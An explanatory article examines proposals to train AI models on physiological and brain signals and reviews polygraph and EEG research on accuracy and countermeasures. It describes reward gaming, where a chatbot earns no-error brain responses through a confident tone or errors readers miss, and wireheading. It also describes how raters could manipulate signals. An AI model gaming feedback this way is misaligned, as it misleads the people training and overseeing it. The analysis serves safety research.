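# Could Physiological Signals Serve as AI Training Feedback Without Being Gamed?

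## What it means to train AI on bodily and brain signals

Physiological signals are measurements of the body or brain, such as heart rate, skin conductance, facial muscle activity or voltages on the scalp. Doctors and psychologists have recorded them for about a century. Since around 2010, a few research groups have also used them as feedback for machines that learn. A person watches a robot or program at work, sensors record the person's reactions, and the machine adjusts its behaviour. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed training the large models behind chatbots the same way. They hope that involuntary reactions will carry more information than the ratings those models now learn from, and be harder for people to fake.

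Feedback is explicit when a person gives a judgment on purpose, for example by scoring an answer or picking the better of two. With implicit feedback, a program called a decoder infers the judgment from reactions that the person wearing the sensors (the wearer) did not offer as an answer. The decoder takes a recording and outputs an estimate of the wearer's mental state, such as a 70% probability that the wearer has just noticed a mistake.

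### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Developers use it late in training, after they have trained the model to continue text from a large corpus and tuned it on examples of the behaviour they want. The model generates several answers to the same request, and human raters choose between them. A second program, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict human approval and can then score any answer. An optimisation procedure adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the model's rule for choosing outputs its policy.

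In the most common version the scores have an exact meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting the scores until these percentages fit the raters' choices as well as possible. When they then train the policy, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the scores are unreliable for answers unlike any that people have judged.

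The policy produces far more answers than anyone could read, so the reward model scores them instead. The policy therefore learns mostly from a prediction of what people would say about its answers.

Complaints about human ratings motivate the interest in bodily and brain signals. *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, an undated post by the Dutch-German neurotechnology company Zander Labs, describes RLHF as hard to scale because it needs many evaluators, whose judgments vary with the task, the interface and their own biases. Raters also usually give a whole answer one rating, which doesn't show which phrase led to it. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Maël Donoso (2026) adds that rating takes real mental effort and captures only part of how people value things.

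### Where a signal could enter

The most radical option is to replace the rating with the decoder's output. Zander Labs proposes this and calls it Neuroadaptive Feedback Learning. Raters would read without pressing a button, and their decoded reactions would serve as the feedback.

Donoso would keep the human ratings and supplement them with physiological signals. A brain signal that tracks value could count as extra reward, added as a term in the usual training objective, and signs of distress could count as a penalty. Signals could also change how the ratings are used. If a rater prefers answer A but the decoder finds little confidence behind the choice, the training program could give that comparison, say, a third of its normal weight. Signs of surprise could help identify which outputs human raters should examine more closely. The reward model could also learn to predict brain responses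 alongside ratings, which might make it more robust.

If a decoder only sets the weight of a rating, its mistakes make training less efficient or tilt it toward some raters, but a person still deliberately chooses which answer is better. If the decoder replaces the rating, there is no such choice, and its mistakes can change which answer counts as better.

Training on brain signals would also rely on prediction, as RLHF does. Nobody can record a brain response to every output a policy tries, so Donoso expects a neural predictor, a model that predicts the response an output would evoke, to fill the gaps. Such models already exist for other purposes. *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* (Dolan, 2026) describes an open-access tool that generates a synthetic brain-wave recording to match a photograph or a piece of text. A policy that trains against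 such a predictor gets its feedback from two models in a row, one that predicts the recording and one that interprets it, with no living person involved.

### What the sensors record

The candidate signals differ in what they detect, how quickly they respond and what they require of the wearer. The table's entries for brain recordings follow Donoso's comparison of techniques, and the speeds are approximate.

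| Signal | What the sensor picks up | Speed | Burden on the wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp, mostly from the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Milliseconds, but with a poor sense of where in the brain | A cap or headset; portable and cheap |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, by light | Seconds, because blood flow lags behind brain activity | A cap or headband; portable, medium cost |
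| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood flow and oxygen across the whole brain, to about a millimetre | An image about every second, with the same lag | Lying still inside a scanner; expensive |
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, usually on the hand | One to several seconds | Two small electrodes |
| Heart rate | The heartbeat, electrically or by light through the skin | Seconds | A wristband or chest strap |
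| Pupils | The width of the pupil, by camera | A fraction of a second to a second or more | An eye tracker and steady lighting |
| Face | Muscle activity by electrodes, or expression by camera | A fraction of a second | Electrodes on the face, or only a camera |

Donoso's comparison also covers magnetoencephalography, which uses bulky equipment to measure magnetic fields, and electrodes that surgeons place directly on the cortex. Unlike these two methods, wearable sensors suit a room full of paid raters, and engineers can combine them in one device. Voices of VR's *OpenBCI's Project Galea Hands-On & Fusion of Biometric & Physiological Data* describes a virtual-reality headset with ten EEG channels, eye tracking and sensors for muscle, skin and pulse. Most demonstrations built for it used only a couple of those sensors at a time.

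Several of the regions that interest Donoso most, because they respond to reward, value and emotion, lie deep in the brain. An fMRI scanner can record activity there, but EEG, the one method that would add little to the price of a rating session, mainly records the cortex. Donoso hopes that software will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG. That would help, but the reward would then depend on one more guess about the wearer's brain activity.

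Signals from the rest of the body are cheap and robust but ambiguous. Sweating increases with both excitement and fear, and pupils widen with interest, mental effort and dim light. Donoso suggests that such measures could reveal "well-being, surprise, stress, attention, conflict, or cognitive effort". Training should reward some of these six states and not others, so it requires identifying which one a signal reflects.

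### Who proposed it, and why

Brain signals were used to train robots before AI safety researchers took up the idea. Donoso traces a line of experiments from 2010 onward in which reward and error signals from EEG guided learning robots. In AI safety, the interest came from the problem of alignment, which is how to get AI systems to act on human intentions and values. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long, drawing largely on conversations with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, sketched how brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass brain activity to a computer, might help. Several alignment schemes of the time relied on a person approving or disapproving of what a model did, which conveys little information, and a brain recording might convey more. Half an hour of brain recording would certainly yield more data than half an hour of typing, but Hubinger wanted an estimate of how much of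 it would be meaningful once the noise was removed.

Long acknowledged that someone would first have to match recordings to actual sentiments, and that it was unclear whether the result would beat asking people for a score from 1 to 10. That comparison remains a good test of the idea. Long also mentioned facial expression, pupils, heart rate and skin conductance as other data sources, but the safety researchers Long consulted knew of nobody in their field using them. Work on language alone was cheaper and looked more promising.

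In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways neurotechnology might help with AI alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* groups their ideas into six clusters, including brain emulation, cognitive enhancement and brain interfaces as a "reward signal". The reward-signal idea had two versions. In the offline version, very large numbers of people would wear cheap devices that measure well-being, and developers would later use the results in training. In the live version, an AI system would present hypothetical actions to people and learn from their reactions in real time. Participants worried that the hardware would arrive only after the general-purpose AI it was supposed to make safe. Separate groups ranked the clusters by timeline, feasibility and impact, but nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly ranked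 cost themselves.

In December 2023, AE Studio, a software consultancy with a background in brain-computer interfaces, included the idea in a list of ten neglected approaches to alignment, under the name "Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback". It hoped for reward signals that would be more faithful and better fitted to the individual, but said the gain in quality had to outweigh the cost of extracting the signal. One early reader objected that the plan invited wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward instead of doing what the reward is for. AE Studio agreed that the concern was real.

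The idea has since appeared in academic work. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) include fine-tuning AI on brain data in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, their survey of what neuroscience could offer. They describe many of the proposals they cover as embryonic and found mostly in white papers and blog posts. The subtitle of *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) describes it as a step towards reinforcement learning from neural feedback.

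Donoso's January 2026 paper makes the fullest case for training large language models on brain signals, a method Donoso calls "reinforcement learning from human brain". Donoso writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for the person's observable actions. Voluntary actions start in the brain, so whatever a rating expresses was part of B(t) before it became part of A(t). Recordings give only an approximation, B\*(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B\*(t) still contains something that never reaches A(t), such as the hesitation behind a firm-looking choice.

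The claim about B(t) is hard to dispute, but the one about B\*(t) is more speculative. The recording may lose the extra information that would be useful, or that information may reflect the wearer's hunger, boredom or sore neck rather than the answer on the screen. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, presents the paper as theory that still needs experiments and treats brain data as a complement to ratings. Donoso also cites a sensible criterion from Patrick Mineault's group, that brain data is worth collecting when it costs less than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot reveal the same information.

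Public money had by then gone into a related project. Cyberagentur, the German state's agency for cybersecurity research, signed a contract worth about 30 million euros with Zander Labs on 15 December 2023, according to its *Revolution in neuro-adaptive human-machine interaction* (2023). The company had beaten four competitors. Its four-year project, Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems, uses passive brain-computer interfaces, which read brain activity while the user gets on with a task, without requiring them to imagine a movement or concentrate on a command. Thorsten Zander, who leads the company, wants "AI applications that learn directly from the human brain". The project is due to end with four demonstrators for internal and external security, so the funder is at least as interested in smoother control of machines as in alignment.

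Commercial trials followed in 2026. In March, Zander Labs announced its entry into the United States and began looking for partners in defence, robotics and healthcare. Сизов (2026) reports in *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (in Ukrainian) that by July the data company Encord was running a trial in a Californian warehouse. Workers pulled blocks from a Jenga tower while a headset filmed what they saw and recorded their brain waves. Encord uses the recordings to label moments of error, intention or surprise in robot training data. It plans to test a first dataset on its customers' models to see whether the labels help before deciding on a larger effort. In October, *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) described a system designed to detect the brain's "that's not what I meant" response so that an AI can notice a misunderstanding and correct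 itself immediately.

### The case for reading reactions

Zander Labs illustrates the appeal with the example of a search drone. An operator who knows the terrain watches the drone look for a missing person and senses that it is heading the wrong way. The operator's brain produces an error response before the operator touches the controls, and a decoder passes that response on as a correction. The operator doesn't have to stop to give a rating, and the feedback arrives in time to change the drone's course.

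Engineers are most interested in the error-related potential, a brief EEG response that occurs after a person makes or sees an error. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues for using it because the response is automatic, the recording is continuous and nearly immediate, and collecting it does not interrupt the task. The same paper acknowledges that many systems need a calibration session, in which engineers adjust the decoder to each user, so preparation partly offsets the effort the wearer saves by not giving ratings.

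The speed and density of physiological signals could matter most for long outputs. Eye tracking shows which words a reader is looking at, so a decoder could tie a moment of surprise to one phrase, whereas an ordinary rating covers the whole page. But the volume of data can mislead. A ten-channel EEG headset that samples each channel 250 times a second yields 150,000 numbers in a minute of reading, while a conventional rater gives a single choice. Very few of those numbers concern the quality of the text. Their value depends on how much they add to what the choice already shows about the reader's judgment, which can't be determined from the sample rate.

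Sweating, pupil changes and early brain responses are "involuntary" in the sense that they happen without any decision by the wearer. But the wearer may still be able to influence them. People can decide to think about something frightening, for example, which can make them sweat.

### Three ways to corrupt the feedback

A bad answer can get a high reading for different reasons, one being that the wearer deliberately altered the signal. A rater who wants a particular model to win, or wants to finish the session quickly, could tense a muscle, hold a breath, look away or think of something pleasant at the right moment. Lie detection researchers call such tricks countermeasures.

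The decoder may misread an honest reaction. A blink can resemble brain activity in an EEG recording, and a decoder trained on one person's recordings may fail on another's. Donoso notes the more basic problem that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward, since the same region can serve several processes. These errors can occur without anyone cheating, but if they consistently favor one direction, they will still bias the policy in that direction.

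The AI system may also have shaped the reaction itself, in which case the feedback can be bad even though the wearer is honest and the decoder is right. Suppose training rewards a chatbot when the reader's brain shows no signs of error. Correct answers would earn that reward, but so would a confident tone or mistakes that only a specialist would catch, because readers show no error response to errors they don't notice. Earning the reward in either of those last two ways is gaming, because the measured signal improves while the thing it should measure does not. The system doesn't have to intend this, since optimisation makes whatever scored well more frequent, regardless of why it scored well.

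Each cause needs a different fix. Checking the wearer does not correct a badly calibrated decoder, and even a perfect decoder would accurately record a manipulated reaction.

The polygraph is the best-known attempt to read the truth from the body, but it is an imperfect guide to AI training because the possible adversary is different. A polygraph measures someone who may have every reason to hide the truth, and the method depends on that person being unable to control the readings. In AI training, the sensors are on the person judging the system, who usually has no motive to deceive anyone. The possible adversary is the system, which has no sensors on it and chooses what the judge sees.

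That reversal makes an involuntary signal less useful. A reaction that people cannot easily fake offers some protection against a dishonest rater, but none against a system that has learned to provoke it. Relying on such a signal may make matters worse, because a person who suspects flattery can withhold a high rating more easily than they can keep themselves from feeling pleased.

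## What polygraph research shows about validity and countermeasures

Researchers have studied the polygraph for much longer than any decoder proposed for AI training. Their findings bear on whether a bodily reaction used as a training signal would reveal its cause, and how much a person could change the reaction on purpose. Researchers have also run similar tests with brain recordings since the 1980s, so their results can be used to check whether recording from the scalp instead of the skin helps.

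### How the tests work

A polygraph records several bodily signals while a person answers questions. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) lists breathing, sweating, relative blood pressure and, often, changes in the small blood vessels. None of these signals responds only to lying, so an examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions. The two main test formats use different comparisons.

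The comparison question test is the most widely used format. Suppose cash has gone missing from an office safe. The examiner asks roughly three relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", and roughly three comparison questions about vaguer past conduct, such as "Before you worked here, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" The examiner words the comparison questions so that nearly everyone will lie, or at least feel unsure of their answer. A thief should react more strongly to the question about the safe, while an innocent person should worry more about the comparison question because they can truthfully deny the theft. The examiner scores each pair of reactions, often from −3 to +3, and adds up the scores over several rounds. A high enough total counts as truthful, a low enough one as deceptive, and anything between as inconclusive.

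The concealed information test checks whether a person recognises details that only the culprit and the investigators should know. If a burglar took a clock, the examiner might name a candlestick, a camera, a clock, a vase and a radio, and the person answers "no" to each. An innocent person has no reason to single out the clock, so the clock will draw their strongest reaction about one time in five by chance. With six such questions about different details, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right item every time is 1 in 5^6, or 1 in 15,625.

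That calculation gives the format a clearer logic than the comparison question test, but the calculation holds only if the details stayed secret and the culprit noticed them. Real cases seldom meet those conditions. Honts and colleagues estimate that police in Japan, the only country where police use the format widely, applied it to about 0.6% of the criminal cases they investigated in 2018.

The brain version usually measures the P300, a positive voltage wave that appears roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful to them. The wave is small relative to the brain's background activity, so researchers average recordings from many presentations. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), a reliable measurement typically takes several hundred. That would be awkward in AI training, because a rater normally reads an answer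 once, and a mistake that surprised them the first time would hardly surprise them the fiftieth.

### Why a strong reaction does not identify its cause

Fear, surprise, effort and recognition can all produce reactions that an examiner takes as signs of lying. This is the specificity problem. Even if every lie raised a person's arousal, an examiner would still need to know how often raised arousal comes from a lie, and that depends on how often other things raise it.

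Fear is the obvious rival explanation. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the fullest review of the field, was written by a US National Research Council committee and describes two opposite predictions about what happens when the stakes rise. Guilty people may become more afraid of exposure, which would make them easier to detect. Innocent people may become more afraid of a false accusation, which would make them look guilty. The committee could not determine from theory or data which effect is larger.

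The concealed information test avoids some of this trouble by testing for recognition, but recognition is also ambiguous. Murphy and Rissman describe an EEG study in which participants who learned about a planned theft but did not carry it out had brain responses nearly indistinguishable from those of participants who had stolen the item. An fMRI study with much richer data had the same limitation. Its decoder could detect whether someone knew the details of a staged crime, but did no better than chance at distinguishing whether they had committed it, only planned it or read about it.

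Even the P300 probably has more than one cause. In *Decoding deception with the P300* (2025), Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner give two explanations for why the wave grows when people hide what they know. Familiar items may attract more attention, or people may be working harder to suppress what they know. Knappe and colleagues think both processes probably contribute, perhaps along with emotion and the effort of remembering, and that the recorded wave is the sum of their effects.

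Another experiment that Murphy and Rissman review is more relevant to AI training. Participants studied 200 faces and then, inside an fMRI scanner, judged whether they had seen each of 400 faces before. Researchers trained a decoder on the trials that participants got right, and it distinguished old faces from new ones 83% of the time. When participants were wrong, its accuracy at this task was close to chance. It had learned to detect whether participants believed they had seen a face, and a decoder applied to a rater's brain activity would presumably also detect what the rater believes, even when the rater is mistaken.

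Polygraph examiners also have trouble locating the cause of a reaction within a session. In several screening studies that the National Research Council reviewed, examiners picked out deceptive people better than chance but could not reliably tell which of their answers were lies. Two other studies had better results. The committee noted that where examiners failed, an interrogator following up on the suspicious question might as well have chosen it by flipping a coin. Linking a rater's reaction to a single phrase in a long answer is a similar task. Eye tracking would help, but accuracy over a whole session doesn't show that a method can identify which part caused the reaction.

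### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy but judged that only 57 met minimal scientific standards and reported data it could use to estimate accuracy. Most were laboratory studies, in which students, military trainees or other volunteers took the test, often after a staged crime. The laboratory studies supplied 52 datasets with 3,099 examinations. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91.

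An examiner who sets a lenient cutoff catches more liars, which raises the sensitivity, but also flags more truthful people, which raises the false positive rate. The accuracy index summarises this trade-off. It is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. At 0.86, the truthful person looks more suspicious in about one out of seven such pairs.

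This differs from the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on the cutoff and on how many of the people tested are lying. If p is the share who are lying, then

share correct = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose a very strict cutoff gives a sensitivity of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. If half the people tested are lying, the test is correct about 60% of the time. If one in a thousand is lying, the same test is correct about 99.5% of the time, mainly because it passes nearly everybody and nearly everybody is honest.

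The committee used a hypothetical example of this kind to warn agencies that screen their staff. A test with an index of 0.90 classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight out of ten spies pass. In a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, the test would make about 50 errors by missing eight spies and putting some 40 loyal employees under suspicion. An agency that trusted everyone without testing would make only ten errors. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, setting the cutoff to catch eight of the ten spies would also flag more than 1,600 loyal employees, and only about one in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy.

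A decoder would have the same problem if the AI system made few mistakes, because most of the decoder's alarms would be false even if its accuracy were high.

Seven more datasets, with 582 tests in total, came from criminal investigations. Their indexes ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. The committee could not statistically distinguish this median from the laboratory figure.

The differences between studies are at least as informative as the medians. Among studies with a false positive rate near 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. With a false positive rate of about 30%, it still ranged from roughly 64% to 100%. Small samples explain part of that spread, since the typical laboratory dataset had only 48 participants, but the committee thought they could not explain all of it. It found little pattern by test format, study quality or source of funding. Concealed information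 tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests, 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference could easily be chance. Newer studies did no better than older ones. These results gave little basis for predicting where in the range the test would fall in a new setting.

### Why real accuracy is probably lower

The committee thought that even the range from 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstated how well the polygraph works in real investigations. It compared the polygraph to medical tests, which seldom do as well in ordinary clinics as in the studies that introduce them. Laboratory polygraph studies use well-maintained equipment and skilled examiners. They usually test people immediately after a clear-cut event, while real suspects may have had weeks to forget details or get used to their story.

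Many field studies have a different weakness because they rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and it flags 70 of them. Detectives question those 70 hard and 40 confess, while the 30 the test missed go home without confessing. A study that includes only the cases with confessions will contain 40 guilty people, all of whom the test flagged, so it will report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 70%. Innocent suspects whom the test wrongly flags can also be missing from the data, because detectives may stop looking for the real culprit, whose confession would have exposed the mistake.

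A better design would randomly vary some part of the test in real examinations and later check the results against independent evidence. The committee found no such experiment in the literature on polygraph accuracy.

Researchers also excluded some errors from three studies by the US Defense Department's polygraph institute. Examiners who had flagged a truthful person could question that person further and look for an innocent explanation of the reaction. When they found one, the researchers sometimes dropped the person from the study. Nobody looked for such explanations among the people whom examiners had correctly flagged. One of these studies reported a sensitivity of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%, and the false positive rate would presumably have been higher without the removals. Engineers who clean up brain recordings could make a similar mistake by discarding a recording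 as noisy mainly because the decoder got it wrong.

### The dispute since 2003

Researchers still disagree about how much of this criticism holds. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, concluded from a review that the quality of research had changed little in the intervening 15 years. In their view, the comparison question test beats chance, but its error rate remains unknown. They also accuse the test's supporters of misrepresenting the National Research Council's findings, which some had cited as evidence that the test is at least 90% accurate.

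Honts and colleagues reached a much more favourable view from a larger collection of studies, 43% of which appeared after the council stopped collecting data. They pooled 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. Their main measure, the correlation between the truth and the test result, was 0.69, which converts to an accuracy index of about 0.91. They counted an inconclusive result as halfway between truthful and deceptive. They also report that examiners caught 88% of liars and cleared 84% of truthful people, but they call those two pooled figures suspect because the studies used different scoring methods and decision rules.

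Honts and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 in real cases, against 0.64 in experiments. Accuracy also rose with participants' motivation. They take this as evidence that laboratory results carry over to the field. These results would fit the theory that liars react more strongly when they have more to lose. But selecting cases by confession would also make field studies look more accurate than experiments, and pooling more of these studies doesn't restore the missing cases. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

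The researchers' backgrounds are also relevant, because Honts has studied the test since 1980 and Handler works for Converus, which sells lie detection technology. But they deliberately included weak studies to avoid suspicion of picking favourable ones, and they found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The two camps disagree less about the average result of published studies than about whether to trust it outside them.

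Brain recordings have not clearly raised the ceiling. Knappe and colleagues pooled 54 results from P300 tests and found an average effect size of 1.59. This measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. They convert it to the accuracy index with the formula

index = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An effect of 1.59 gives an index of about 0.87, very close to the polygraph's 0.86. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ in their tasks and participants, but it gives no support to the idea that a signal from the brain must be far more accurate than one from the skin.

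The effect also varies widely around the average. Knappe and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87, which corresponds to an index between 0.59 and 0.98. Tests for a person's own name, birthday or similar details had an average effect of 1.95, while tests for details of a staged crime averaged 1.11. Other differences between the studies may explain part of that gap, but it would make sense for a person's own name to produce an unusually clear response. A slightly misleading sentence in a chatbot's answer is a much weaker stimulus.

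All of these P300 experiments took place in laboratories, mostly with healthy young adults. *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that physiological and brain-based methods detect lies better than people who rely on a speaker's demeanour, but remain well below the legal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

AI training can use a lower standard than a criminal court, because a noisy reward can still be useful if its errors average out over many examples. But errors with a recurring cause, such as fear or familiarity, do not average out.

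### How far countermeasures lower accuracy

The figures so far come mainly from people who were not trained to beat the test. Researchers have also taught participants countermeasures, which can be physical (using the body) or mental (using only thoughts). Both test formats depend on a difference between reactions, so changing that difference can change the verdict.

In the polygraph studies that the National Research Council reviewed, very short training in countermeasures made deceptive participants substantially harder to detect. Physical countermeasures generally worked better than mental ones, and combining the two was probably most effective. Studies of drugs had inconsistent results, and most found little effect.

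The committee had reservations about this evidence too. Most of the studies that found large effects came from Honts and collaborators, and all of them used staged crimes. Few checked whether the countermeasure had changed the body's reactions in the intended way. Nobody had published a study of people with strong motives and extensive training, the people a security agency worries about most. The laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

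Some signals also resist countermeasures better than others. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview from 2012, describes two experiments in which mental countermeasures significantly reduced detection from skin conductance but had no observable effect on a measure of breathing. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, report a similar difference in another study and mixed results in earlier ones. A system that combines several sensors might therefore be harder to fool than one that measures only skin conductance, at least until people learn to target the other sensors.

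EEG tests were vulnerable to countermeasures from early on. In one small experiment from 2004 that Knappe and colleagues include, a P300 test detected 82% of guilty participants in the first week and 18% a week later, when participants used countermeasures. In another, from 2008, the detection rate fell from 47% to between 11% and 27%, depending on the countermeasure.

Researchers responded by redesigning the test. In the older version, participants had to judge an item while also watching for a special target, and the two tasks competed for attention. In the newer complex trial protocol, participants first acknowledge seeing an item, then about a second later decide whether a second item is the target. Separating the tasks gives a clearer P300 to the concealed detail and makes the test harder to manipulate.

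Knappe and colleagues found that countermeasures weakened the older protocol but not the newer one. In a model that accounted for the protocol and the type of experiment, countermeasures lowered the effect by 1.05 under the older protocol, while a positive adjustment of 1.11 offset that loss under the newer one. The simple average across both protocols shows a smaller difference, with an effect of 1.35 with countermeasures and 1.67 without, which was not statistically significant. Many of the countermeasure studies used the newer protocol, so this average mixes a vulnerable test with a resistant one. For staged crimes, the model's estimates imply the following effects, with the corresponding accuracy index in brackets.

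| Test version | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Older protocol | 1.30 (0.82) | 0.25 (0.57) |
| Complex trial protocol | 1.24 (0.81) | 1.30 (0.82) |

At 0.57, the test is only slightly better than a coin toss. The apparent full recovery is less certain, because the model was exploratory and the confidence interval for the adjustment runs from 0.03 to 2.19. In one study of the newer protocol, countermeasures still reduced detection of guilty participants, from 100% to 92%, 83% and 71% as they applied them to more of the items. Murphy and Rissman describe another in which trained participants lowered detection from more than 90% to a little over 80%. They also mention two studies in which people deliberately weakened their P300 responses to memories of events, although responses to a fact as familiar as one's own name may be harder to suppress.

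Murphy and Rissman review evidence that people can also defeat fMRI decoders, even though these decoders look for patterns across the whole brain and a person has no obvious way to know which pattern matters. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, researchers asked participants to hide which faces they recognised and gave them a simple mental strategy. The decoder's accuracy fell to chance. Participants did not need to understand the decoder or control any particular brain region, because changing what they were thinking changed the recorded pattern.

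### Whether faster responses resist better

Some brain responses begin within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for a deliberate reaction, so they might be harder to manipulate than sweating.

*The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested 90 people in three groups: innocent, guilty, and guilty with training in a mental countermeasure. Both guilty groups stole a ring from a drawer. During the EEG test, participants saw the name of an item, denied recognising it if they had something to hide, and then received points that supposedly showed whether the machine had classified their answer as truthful. The points for the stolen item and the neutral items were actually random.

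The countermeasure weakened the P300 to the ring's name. The difference between the ring and the neutral items shrank from an effect of 1.17 in the ordinary guilty group to 0.50 in the trained group. But the brain's responses to the points remained just as informative. One, the feedback-related negativity, peaked about 240 milliseconds after the points appeared. It belongs to the same family as the error signals engineers want to use for training. The other, a second P300, peaked at about 460 milliseconds and had an accuracy index of 0.86 despite the countermeasure.

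The countermeasure weakened the P300 to the items but not the P300 to the points. Both appeared in the same general time range, so speed does not explain the difference very well. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to motivation. Participants who were trying to hide something cared about whether they had succeeded, and the countermeasure did not change that. It also targeted the items, and nobody had trained the participants to alter their reactions to the points. The study therefore shows that one countermeasure failed to affect a signal it did not target. A rater who knew that the system used their feedback responses might try a different countermeasure.

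In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) presented items so quickly that participants were barely aware of most of them but could still notice a familiar one. This left participants little time to work out what each item was for and respond strategically. The defence is sensible for names and other single items, but it would be of little use for judging a chatbot's answer, because people need time to read a paragraph and decide whether it is correct, and that also gives them time to manage their reactions.

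### Whether anyone notices

Research gives little support to polygraph examiners' common claim that they can spot countermeasures. According to the National Research Council, one early study suggested that examiners could detect them, but later studies by the same researchers found that they did it poorly. Motion sensors caught some physical countermeasures, though their general effectiveness was unclear. The committee found no evidence that examiners could detect mental countermeasures, and the 2012 overview treats these as potentially the most harmful for that reason.

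EEG researchers found that people who used countermeasures during the newer protocol took longer to press the response button, but with further training, participants learned to avoid the delay. An AI developer could probably catch careless attempts by checking for unusual response times or movement, but a person who changed only their thoughts could leave a recording that looks normal.

Suspicion of countermeasures also harms honest people. The National Research Council cites studies in which many innocent participants said they had tried to influence the test, usually to make sure they passed. Some countermeasures made innocent people look more deceptive. In a workforce with very few spies, a detector for countermeasures would mostly flag loyal employees who were nervous about passing.

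### Which raters might alter their readings

Most raters have no motive to deceive, but some might. A rater who has invested in an AI company or has friends there could favour its model, and one with strong political views could try to push a model toward them. A state or a competitor could also place people in a rating programme, which is a more serious possibility for the security uses that Cyberagentur is funding.

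The payment system could also create a motive to manipulate the readings. If a company used the same sensors to check whether raters were paying attention, and based their pay on the results, raters would have an incentive to look attentive even when bored. They might also try to control their readings if the company kept the recordings. There is a precedent in polygraph studies, where many innocent participants tried to influence the result even though they had nothing to hide.

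None of this makes physiological feedback worse than ratings when the rater is dishonest. A rater who wants the worse answer to win can choose it without any training, whereas altering a brain response takes at least some effort and may fail. A signal might therefore still make cheating harder, especially if developers compared it with the rater's stated choice. But the countermeasure research shows that developers can't treat the signal as a direct view of the rater's honest opinion just because it is involuntary.

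Involuntary reactions depend on what people attend to, what they think about and how they interpret what is in front of them, all of which they can partly control. The National Research Council concluded from basic physiology that people can consciously control a wide range of bodily responses to some degree. A training programme would also lack some of the safeguards of a formal test. In a concealed information test, the examiner chooses the neutral items and knows which detail matters, but a new chatbot answer has no matched alternatives to show how the rater reacts when nothing is wrong.

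Other people can also influence the reaction. A 2013 article, *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, warns that a questioner who expects guilt may reveal that expectation through tone of voice or mannerisms, which is likely to affect the suspect's brain activity during the scan. This can happen without the suspect cooperating or even noticing. In AI training, the system's own output could have a similar effect on the wearer.

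## What error-related potentials measure and how they are decoded

Sweating and the P300 are hard to interpret, in large part because they follow many kinds of event. The error-related potential, or ErrP, looks more specific because it follows events the person takes to be mistakes. Its value to an AI developer depends on whether it marks bad events or merely unexpected ones, and on whether it ever appears when the person has missed the mistake.

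### The shape of the response

Psychologists first described the response in the early 1990s, in people who had to press the right button as fast as they could. About 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong press, the voltage over the front and top of the head dips briefly. This dip is called the error-related negativity (ERN). A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows farther back on the head, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the press.

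In other tasks, people can't know they were wrong until they are told. The dip then comes about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the negative feedback and is called the feedback-related negativity, or FRN. It also appeared in the countermeasure study with the stolen ring.

Mistakes by a machine produce a similar pattern. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed the first decade of attempts to use it. In people operating a cursor through a brain-computer interface, the average response to a wrong movement differs from the average response to a correct one by a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative peak at about 250 and another positive peak at about 320. Engineers use "ErrP" for all of these patterns, although Chavarriaga and colleagues consider it unclear how far the patterns share an underlying process.

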